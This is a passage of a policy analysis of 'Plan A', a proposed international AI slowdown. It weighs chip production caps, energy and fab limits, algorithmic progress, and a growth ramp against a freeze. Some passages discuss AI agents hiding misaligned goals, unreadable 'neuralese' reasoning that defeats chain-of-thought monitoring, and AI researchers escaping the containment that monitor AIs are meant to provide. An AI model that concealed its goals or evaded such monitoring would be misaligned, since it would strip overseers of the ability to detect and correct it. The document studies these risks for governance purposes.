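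If production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from 2030, it will have risen 98-fold by 2035, less than a tenth of the increase the illustrative schedule allows. The limit then slows to 1.5-fold annual growth, but production would still take almost five more years to reach it. The limit would first restrict production in 2040, when unrestricted production would be 9,537 times its 2030 level and the limit would be 7,776 times that level.

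A limit so far above actual production also allows a sudden surge. In 2035 factories could legally make ten times as much as the trend implies, if they had the capacity. The treaty could prevent this by setting each limit at four times the previous year's actual output, rather than fixing the limits in advance. If output had grown 2.5-fold a year up to 2034, the limit for 2035 would then be 156 units instead of 1,024. But manufacturers would have a reason to produce as much as possible each year to raise the next year's limit.

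In Plan A's scenario, by contrast, the same fourfold limit would restrict growth immediately, because the plan has the stock growing fivefold a year. After three years at those two rates, the plan's production would be almost twice the limit. Whether a fourfold limit restricts production or is too high to reach depends on how fast the world can build chips.

### Electricity

A stock that grows fourfold a year for five years ends up with 1,024 times the computing capacity. Its power demand grows less, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If computing performance per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, it rises 5.4-fold over the five years, and power demand rises about 190-fold (1,024 ÷ 5.4). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slightly slower improvement in AI supercomputers, 1.34-fold a year, which would make the increase about 237-fold.

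Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Multiplying that by 190 gives 5,700 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres, including those not used for AI, will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. That implies world demand of nearly 32,000 terawatt-hours, or an average of about 3,600 gigawatts. AI alone would therefore need about 1.6 times as much electricity as the whole world is expected to use in 2030.

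This estimate starts from 2026 capacity, so it is too low for a ramp that begins in 2030. It is hard to judge how much too low, because the forecasts differ widely. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2031, while the International Energy Agency's figure for all data centres in 2030 works out to an average of 108 gigawatts. Data centres don't run at full power all the time, but that explains only some of the difference.

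If chip efficiency doubled every year, a rate nobody has sustained, 1,024 times the capacity would need only 32 times the power. That is about 960 gigawatts, still more than a quarter of the projected world demand. In the later phase of the schedule, with capacity growing 1.5-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold a year, electricity demand rises by only 7 per cent a year.

### Fabs, lithography and memory

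Even if the computing power per wafer grows 1.4-fold a year, chip factories must also increase the number of wafers 2.9-fold a year, or 190-fold over five years. Until recently AI companies avoided this problem by outbidding smartphone makers and other customers for existing factory capacity, but they can't do so for much longer. Enverus, an energy analysis firm, estimates that AI chips accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of the work done by the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, ASML's most advanced type, in 2025. If AI took all of it, wafer output for AI would rise four- or fivefold, but only once, which would cover about a year and a half of the schedule.

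After that, growth would have to come from new factories. CNAS estimates that building an advanced fab takes two to four years, sometimes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about two years for a substantial upgrade to an existing plant and four to five for a new one, including permits. Under the schedule, a company that needs two years to build would have to plan for eight times as many wafers as the industry makes when construction starts. If it needs four years, it would have to plan for 67 times as many. Companies would therefore have to order most of the factories for 2035 between 2031 and 2033, when production would still be between 4 and 64 units.

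Lithography machines take 12 to 18 months from order to delivery, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031, drawing on an estimate by Dylan Patel, assumes that the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031. If they made nothing else, these machines could in theory make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI capacity from 2026 onwards, less than a sixth of the 5,700 gigawatts in the electricity estimate. ASML is expanding far more slowly than the schedule requires. It plans to raise its production capacity by about 30 per cent in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's investor newsletter, *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*.

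Memory leaves even less room for taking supply from other customers. CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers, which is also used to make HBM. Taking all the remaining DRAM would not double the supply to AI. HBM also needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and improvements in memory density have stalled over the past decade, so more output requires more factories. The total bandwidth of the HBM supplied to AI has grown more than fourfold a year, so such growth is possible while manufacturers can still convert production lines that served other customers. The head of SK Hynix has said that the current shortage could last until 2030.

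The only published estimate of how far a shortage of skilled workers will limit chip production gives no reason to rule out fourfold annual growth. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that the shortage makes it unlikely that chip manufacturing will support more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 quadrupled every year and ran without pause, they would perform about 10³⁵ operations by the end of 2034, a tenth of that limit. Electricity and factories are much tighter limits.

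### Money

Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. In August 2026 Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that performance per dollar had risen about 49 per cent a year. If performance per dollar improved at that pace for the whole data centre, fourfold annual growth would require spending to rise 2.7-fold a year, or 139-fold over five years. Starting from $1 trillion, annual spending would reach $139 trillion, more than today's world output.

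Epoch describes much slower growth under ordinary conditions. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 per cent a year, and it already takes up most of their operating profits. Epoch concludes that sustaining fourfold growth from a base of about $1 trillion would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Investors would also have to commit the money before seeing results. In its work on lead times, Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between planning a project and putting it into use by roughly a year, which makes investors proceed in smaller steps.

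### The industry that Plan A assumes

Plan A avoids these limits by assuming a different economy. In Forethought's account of the plan, AI runs a large new industry with billions of robots that could quickly build fabs, and the chips from those fabs would quickly fill more data centres. The two powers put their fabs and robots into special economic zones, which come to contain most of the physical economy. If such an industry can also build its own power stations and lithography machines, today's budgets and construction times are a poor guide to what it could achieve.

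The assumption is most plausible for the later years. Plan A's deal comes in 2029 and fivefold growth begins in 2030, so the first years' chips would have to come from fabs started before the deal or from capacity diverted from phones and computers. That capacity can be diverted only once, and a robot workforce would take time to build. The plan therefore needs either a large industrial acceleration before 2030 or much faster construction right after. Epoch AI accepts that robots and automated design could shorten lead times but calls these effects very speculative.

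Robots that can build fabs need capable AI and many chips to run it, but Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030, so the AI of that date would have to be good enough to run the industrial expansion. This is at least consistent with the scenario, in which AI is by then close to automating AI research, but building a clean room takes different skills. If the industrial boom came late, the fivefold ramp would too, and a production cap set to match it would have no effect in the meantime.

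### Idle factories after the ramp

Regardless of what drives their construction, many fabs will be underused once the growth schedule rises more slowly than chips improve. Under the illustrative schedule, chip production keeps rising after 2035. If the computing power per wafer grows 1.4-fold a year, 1.5-fold annual growth in production requires 7 per cent more wafers each year, which keeps the fabs busy. If production instead grows 1.25-fold a year after 2035, the number of wafers needed falls by 11 per cent a year, and about 43 per cent of capacity would be idle by 2040.

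Other customers couldn't absorb the surplus. Orders for phone, computer and car chips might fill a large part of today's factories, but not those of an industry that had grown 190-fold to supply AI.

Companies that make factory equipment would suffer first and most, even at 1.5-fold growth. Chipmakers would add enough fab capacity in 2035 for 124 times the wafers that AI used in 2030, but only enough for 14 times in 2036. Orders for lithography machines and other tools, excluding replacements, would fall by almost 90 per cent in a year.

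Manufacturers are wary of being left with surplus capacity, which makes them less willing to build. CNAS describes how memory makers repeatedly overbuilt after a surge in demand, until bankruptcies cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the AI boom, partly because they had surplus capacity after the pandemic. With a published schedule, manufacturers would know exactly when the next slump was due, and they would probably build too little for the fast phase unless governments guaranteed purchases or agreed to compensate them for closing plants in 2035.

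The more serious problem for the treaty is that owners can restart idle capacity quickly. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at around 70 per cent of capacity early in 2025 and near or above 100 per cent by the end of the year, and the company delayed maintenance to increase output. Under Plan A's path, with the middle rate of slowdown, factories would make 369 units in 2034. The same factories could make about 707, because they made 505 the year before and each wafer would now yield 1.4 times as much. If they all ran at full capacity that year, the excess would equal a third of the world's declared stock. Owners of idle plants would also have a constant financial reason to lobby for a higher limit.

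Surplus factories also weaken any threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Davidson points out that the chip factories would have to be destroyed too, or the violator could quickly rebuild. On the illustrative schedule, the world's factories in 2036 could replace every AI chip that existed at the end of 2035 in less than eleven months.

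## How far a limit on chips slows AI progress

A growth schedule controls the amount of AI hardware, but developers get more out of the same hardware every year through better model designs, training methods and data. Effective compute measures the two together. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, defines it as physical compute multiplied by software. If one operation with 2025 methods achieves as much as ten with 2020 methods, a developer who keeps the same chips from 2020 to 2025 ends up with ten times the effective compute.

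The table shows how many years effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold at different growth rates for the chip stock and algorithmic efficiency.

| Growth in the chip stock | Methods don't improve | Methods improve 3x a year | Methods improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 1.5x a year | 17.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 2.5x a year | 7.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 4x a year | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

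Effective compute is the stock of AI chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on them. If methods did not improve, slowing the stock's growth from 2.5-fold a year, about today's rate, to 1.5-fold would delay a thousandfold increase in effective compute by more than nine years. The delay falls to 14 months if methods improve threefold a year, and to seven months if they improve sixfold. A production cap can't fully offset even threefold improvement, because the stock would have to shrink by two thirds every year, and existing chips would go on working for years even if every factory closed.

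The table treats hardware and methods as independent. If better methods depend on more chips, a cap slows progress much more than the table shows.

### How fast methods improve

Most later work cites a threefold improvement a year, a figure from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

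*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the figure at about sixfold. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, stop being informative once models score close to 100 per cent, so the paper uses 1,324 test results to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty, and is 50 per cent when the two are equal. GPT-4's ability is 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5's is 2.65.

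They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data but differ in training compute, so comparing them shows how much extra compute improves ability. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models from all developers, ability rose by about 0.30 points a year more than the growth in training compute could explain, and Ho and colleagues attribute this remainder to better methods. Gaining the same 0.30 points from compute alone would take about six times as much compute.

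The plausible range for yearly improvement in methods runs from none to 50-fold, mostly because estimates of how much compute helps differ between the Llama families. Llama 2 implies a fourfold improvement and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

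The best models gained about 0.55 points a year in total, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The central estimate implies that more than half of recent progress would have continued even if training runs had stayed the same size.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability falls. It comes from the technical governance team that also drafted the treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models that had each set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80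 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Catching up is easier than leading, partly because followers already know that the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives the example of DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because a small model's training total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. MIRI also counted improvements in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. The older threefold figure largely excludes those improvements.

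Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark study, questioned the method. The rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from about twofold for one score level to almost 30,000-fold for another. Shah also suspected that two models with unusually large training runs, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. He withdrew that objection after MIRI's author repeated the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold. He still considers the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and partly because newer models shift some of the compute from training to use, but he agrees that threefold is too low for catching up. He predicted that the training compute needed to match one DeepSeek model of September 2025 would fall about 13-fold within a year, which MIRI's author also thought quite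 likely.

A consortium would need to know both the frontier rate, which affects how capable the largest declared models become, and the catch-up rate, which affects how soon people with few chips can copy them. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. An equally capable one would fit under a ceiling of 10²⁴ after 4.2 years if the number of operations needed fell threefold a year, after 1.7 years if it fell 16-fold a year, and after 1.1 years if it fell 60-fold a year.

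### Experiments need chips

All these estimates come from years when developers' computing capacity was growing very fast, and developers used much of it to look for better methods. They test an idea on small models, then on larger ones, and discard most of what they try. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, by authors from XLab at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. It found that the largest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply work them out on small models and then scale them up.

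With fewer chips, researchers would probably have taken longer to find a well-known mistake in how they trained models. Until 2022, developers divided training compute badly between making models larger and giving them more data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many of those runs.

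Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned this argument into a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent, where length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

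The model has three main assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on effective training compute, meaning training operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
- Algorithmic efficiency improves faster when developers spend more compute on experiments, though new ideas may become harder to find as methods advance.
- Training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute.

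In words, the equations are:

growth of the time horizon = a constant × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = another constant × growth of experimental compute

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so slowing from fourfold to twofold a year halves it. Both terms in the first equation follow research compute, so the time horizon does too. If growth in research compute halves, the time horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14. In the model, methods would still improve if experimental compute stopped growing, but each doubling in efficiency would take longer than the one before.

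Whitfill and colleagues checked the first equation on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship between training compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off for the largest models. They describe this result as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, this slowdown delays an AI system that can do one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one with 80 per cent reliability by seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. When the researchers allowed for the levelling off in their data, the delays grew, from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

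The same calculation applies to a treaty, although OpenAI's slowdown would come from its budget. Suppose research compute follows the world's chip stock, and a cap cuts its growth from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, research compute then grows at 44 per cent of its previous rate. If methods had been improving threefold a year and slow in proportion, they now improve about 1.6-fold. Effective compute takes 7.8 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with 3.4 years without the cap and 4.6 years if methods had kept their pace. Slower research therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the delay.

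Developers could postpone that effect. Epoch AI has found that the leading AI companies don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, so they could outbid other users and keep expanding their experiments under a cap. They could also hire more researchers. Whitfill and colleagues found that with human labour in the second equation, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

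The dates in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast already look late. They extrapolate a steady trend from 2019, but Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that no new kind of method will suddenly change how much ability developers get from their compute. The finding that slower compute growth delays progress by years is more reliable than any of the dates.

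### When AI does the research

By design, the model excludes the case in which AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. In that case, better AI would speed up the search for better methods, which would produce still better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether this loop could keep accelerating without more hardware, and argues that if it could, hardware constraints would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

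Whitfill and colleagues rule out a speed-up from automated researchers by assuming that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. Their version with human labour shows how much the result depends on that assumption. It uses an estimate for OpenAI in which labour has about twice the weight of experimental compute, and it predicts only a small difference because OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. Automated researchers could multiply much faster. A cap would limit their number at first, because they need chips to run on, but every gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more of them.

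The loop would still stall if each new idea needed a large experiment that clever planning could not replace. Nobody has settled whether that is the case, and historical data can't settle it because people did nearly all the research it covers. A cap's effect is therefore most predictable before AI automates research. Plan A's deal comes only a year before companies would otherwise have reached that point.

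### A much more efficient method

Even without automated research, somebody might discover a way of training AI that needs very little compute. One critic of Plan A thinks this will probably happen if researchers can keep sharing ideas freely. The critic also thinks that limits on large data centres would then not prevent disaster.

The human brain is the main reason to take this possibility seriously. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Additional Research for Plan A* estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as one H100. At that speed, a brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, the same as the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. The brain's true speed is very uncertain, and a newborn's brain has already been shaped by a long period of evolution. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, human-level learning doesn't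 require a giant data centre.

The usual reply is that past improvements depended on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷, so a researcher with a small computer would have seen only a modest part of its advantage.

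If most improvements work like this, a cap would slow progress more than is usually estimated. Some of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency would come from larger training runs, and would not appear if runs stayed the same size. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test other assumptions.

But the experimental evidence is narrow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks down past gains by source. It attributes a twofold or perhaps threefold improvement to mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. A response, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the study behind much of this breakdown tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40.

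More importantly, evidence about improvements to language models is of little use in judging an entirely different approach. Plan A's defenders point out that people have long worked on brain-like designs without success. That is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it is not a reason to expect another 15 years of failure, particularly if AI systems help the researchers.

### Why Plan A also limits algorithms

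Plan A lets the chip stock grow rapidly and tries to make larger training runs, rather than better methods, the main source of progress, because inspectors can track chips but can't withdraw a method once it is known. In a reply under *Additional Research for Plan A*, a defender of the plan explains that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not. A new method would help a hidden project at once, while new chips in an inspected data centre would not. The same post acknowledges that the plan would be easier to enforce if it mainly limited compute.

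Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, Washington and Beijing would set the shared ceiling on capability and also allow or ban particular algorithms. Some decisions would be difficult, such as whether to permit a new design that learns from less data but is also easier for people to understand. Training and experiments would take place only in special research data centres, and other data centres could only run approved models.

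The plan would also publish nearly all AI research. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms, because competitors would see any discovery immediately. But hidden projects would see it too. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates, very roughly, that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. About 14 per cent would leak even if researchers lived inside a sealed site and could send nothing out. The plan therefore relies mainly on stopping companies from developing dangerous methods at all.

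The critic who expects a more efficient method thinks publishing new methods would make matters worse. AI has advanced largely because researchers published their discoveries, as Google did with the Transformer, so he would restrict such sharing by law. The AI Futures Project answers that secrecy would make it harder for outside experts to judge whether a system is safe. To reduce this conflict, Plan A would steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed around particular chips.

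A chip cap on its own would leave developers free to choose any method, publish it or keep it secret, and move chips from serving customers to research. A new method would also take effect much faster than a new factory. If someone found a way to halve the compute needed for training, effective compute would double on every chip that could use it. At 1.5-fold growth a year, the stock of chips would take about 20 months to double.

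Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that training an AI that takes a city-sized data centre today might eventually take only the hardware of a university department. Once dangerous AI could be trained on so little hardware, he argues, neither side could be sure the other was keeping the agreement, because a few scattered supercomputers would be easy to hide. He thinks governments could slow this trend with little sacrifice, but that stopping it completely might take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic progress.

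## Fast growth first, or a freeze

Plan A aims to slow AI down, yet it would have the world's stock of chips grow about fivefold a year at first. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. Tom Davidson of Forethought leans towards having countries stop adding chips and let methods improve slowly. All three would have governments delay superintelligence, but they differ on how to use the delay and how much danger there would be if an agreement broke down.

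### The case for a ramp

The argument for rapid growth has four premises:

1. A model that improves by getting larger is easier to oversee than one that improves through a new method.
2. Growth gives countries a reason to stay in the agreement.
3. International agreements tend not to last, so the members can't afford to waste time.
4. The longer the members wait, the more technology weakens the limits.

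The claim about oversight starts from the fact that the most capable models now reason through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. This "chain of thought" lets a person or another AI system look for signs of bad intentions. A model might be more capable on the same chips if it reasoned in its internal numbers instead, but people can't read this kind of reasoning, which researchers call neuralese. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, argues that countries in a verified slowdown could ban neuralese and make up the lost ability with more compute, and it calls this extra compute a safety tax.

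The growth schedule determines how soon developers would have enough compute for readable models. Suppose a readable model needs ten times as much compute as an unreadable one of equal ability, and developers' compute grows in step with the chip stock. Developers would have the extra compute in 20 months if the stock grew fourfold a year, but would wait more than ten years if it grew 25% a year.

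Large models can be unsafe even if people can read their reasoning. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo warns that very capable AI agents with the wrong goals might recognise the problem and hide it until they no longer need to. But the argument for the ramp only requires larger models to be safer than new methods, and Davidson, who criticises the ramp, agrees that progress through compute is probably safer.

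More chips would also allow more AI systems to work as researchers. Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s, then holds it there while those systems work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could do it in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. They would need an enormous number of chips to do that much thinking, which amounts to 100 billion years of human thought every year.

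An early freeze might also leave researchers studying the wrong systems. In the essay's example, if a long pause had come before the invention of the Transformer, safety researchers would later have had to discard most of their findings.

Growth also gives countries something to lose. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, the American government pays each person a dividend tied to compute production. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for sharply falling prices. These figures depend on Plan A's robot-run industrial boom, but there is a precedent for compensating countries that accept limits. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, describes how the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty compensated countries without nuclear weapons by allowing them nuclear power.

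The same benefits could make an agreement harder to sign. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that China would gain access to algorithms and time to catch up, and thinks those are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject.

Scott Alexander gives several reasons in Astral Codex Ten to end a delay within a decade or two. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would reduce the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous model. Alexander also considers the dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks that if these were the only concern, a delay of decades would be justified, but not one of centuries.

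According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by the plan's 2040 deadline. The ramp would then end in a freeze anyway, with about ten thousand times as much computing capacity as at the start.

### How long agreements last

Alexander cites two nuclear precedents to support the claim that agreements tend not to last. The first is START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, together with its successor, New START. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's commentary on its proposal, notes that START took nine years to reach. New START took effect in 2011. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. New START was in force for 15 years but had on-site inspections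 for only nine, and the period with inspections is more relevant to a chip agreement that depends on them.

Alexander's other example is the Iran nuclear deal. It took effect in January 2016, and the United States withdrew in May 2018, 28 months later.

Two treaties are a small sample, and others support a different conclusion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and the Montreal Protocol since 1989. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited expensive hardware, as a chip production cap would, and kept the great powers from building new battleship fleets for more than a decade before it lapsed in 1936. Agreements that limit what rival powers may build do seem fragile, but some have lasted ten years or more.

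Both of Alexander's examples failed for political reasons, not because their limits had become technically useless. A new American president abandoned the Iran deal, and Russia suspended New START during its war in Ukraine. A chip agreement would be exposed to similar shocks, however much its members earned from growth.

The nuclear treaties also lowered their limits over time. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and New START allowed 1,550 deployed ones, so the two countries had far fewer deployed weapons when New START expired than in 1991. But if a chip agreement ends after a ramp, its members will have far more chips than when they signed.

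*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be 6.7 per cent a year, and the chance of failure would be 19 per cent within three years, 29 per cent within five and 82 per cent within 25. The essay treats the estimate as a reason to prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown, which would probably have to last longer.

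The essay also gives its author's personal estimate of the odds of a "great future": 95 per cent if countries carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 per cent if they spend those years under a uniform slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. The 95 per cent assumes that countries follow the plan for the full decade, which, on the co-author's estimate, has about an even chance of happening. Kokotajlo is less optimistic, putting the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if countries adopt Plan A.

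The risk of failure may fall over time. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that the agreement would become more stable as AI systems got better at enforcement and reliable lie detection made cheating harder. That would weaken the case against a long pause. It would also make the early years, when Plan A's chip stock grows fastest, the most dangerous.

### The case for stopping

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that governments should halt progress until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment. They expect this could take decades. Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous system, so they set their limits low. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares this to driving towards a cliff without knowing where the edge is.

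The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research on better methods as well as large training runs, while letting people go on using current AI. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up valuable applications, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian government, but they think continuing the race would be worse.

A less drastic course would be to prepare for a shutdown and wait for clearer evidence. *If Anyone Builds It* advises against waiting, because the evidence might not become much clearer before it was too late. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a compromise proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Both sides of the debate would agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and become more willing to slow down or pause if enough of them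 appeared. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since AI developers have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

MIRI's Nate Soares rejects Plan A's main reason for running so many AI researchers. In comments that Zvi reproduces, he predicts that people using AI systems to work on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely to be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept this. He still thinks Plan A has some chance of producing evidence that would persuade leaders to shut down AI development.

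The disagreement depends on whether people could check research done by AI systems. If they could, a large workforce of AI researchers might achieve more in a few years than people could in centuries. Otherwise, more chips would only produce more convincing mistakes. Plan A partly addresses this by proposing to keep the AI researchers in secure data centres and have AI systems from other companies and countries watch them. That might stop the AI researchers from escaping, but it wouldn't show that their theories of alignment were right.

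**Dismantling the supply chain.** A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post proposes a more thorough freeze. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many existing AI chips, the fabs, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment that makes those machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The commenter expects that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. They could use that time to negotiate a new agreement.

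The commenter first guessed that dismantling would cause a financial loss no more than about twice that of Plan A. Another reader objected that delaying extraordinary growth for a century ought to cost investors much more than delaying it for ten years. The commenter then estimated that the initial market crash under Plan A would be 30 to 50 per cent as large as the crash from dismantling, reasoning that investors would fear from the start that governments might never lift the pause.

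One defender of Plan A replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 of them would gain little in a world full of data centres, but after a decade without a chip industry it might be the most advanced in the world and within a few years of automating AI research.

The commenter answered that spies would have a better than 70 per cent chance of finding such a project, that most of its chips would wear out after about five years, and that a secret AI would have few robots or data centres to take over. The last point is the strongest, because a hidden project would be more dangerous in a world that already had billions of robots.

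According to Zvi, Plan A rejects a complete shutdown as unstable and hard to win support for. A defender of the plan adds that a pause in which AI neither improved nor did much useful work would bring far less benefit, even if any later race were slow.

### The overhang left by a ramp

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement helps them make the next one sooner. Plan A would stop software progress around 2030, just before such an explosion, while the world kept adding chips. Davidson calls these extra chips "dry tinder" because they would make the explosion much faster if the agreement failed.

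His calculation in Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. As a formula:

speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

Under Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make the explosion five times as fast, so it would be 25 times as fast (5²) in 2033 and about 625 times as fast (5⁴) in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

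The illustrative fourfold schedule gives similar results. From the end of 2030, the chip stock grows 51-fold in three years, 819-fold in five and about 13,000-fold in ten. The table shows how long an explosion would last after that growth if it would have taken a year at the end of 2030. It also varies the assumed speed-up, since the figure of five is only an estimate.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
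|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 111 days | 48 days | 21 days |
| 3x | 56 days | 15 days | 4 days |
| 5x | 23 days | 3 days | 12 hours |
| 10x | 7 days | 11 hours | 41 minutes |

Even if each tenfold increase only doubles the speed of progress, if the agreement breaks down after ten years, a year of progress will then take three weeks. That is probably too little time for governments to negotiate a new one.

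The shortest times in the table are not believable, because some research steps have to happen one after another. Researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If such steps took up 10 per cent of the original year, the explosion would last at least 36 days, whatever the number of chips, and if they took up 2 per cent, it would last at least a week. The AI Futures Project's factor may already allow for some of the delay from such steps at the present scale, but nobody has tested whether it still holds after compute has grown ten-thousandfold.

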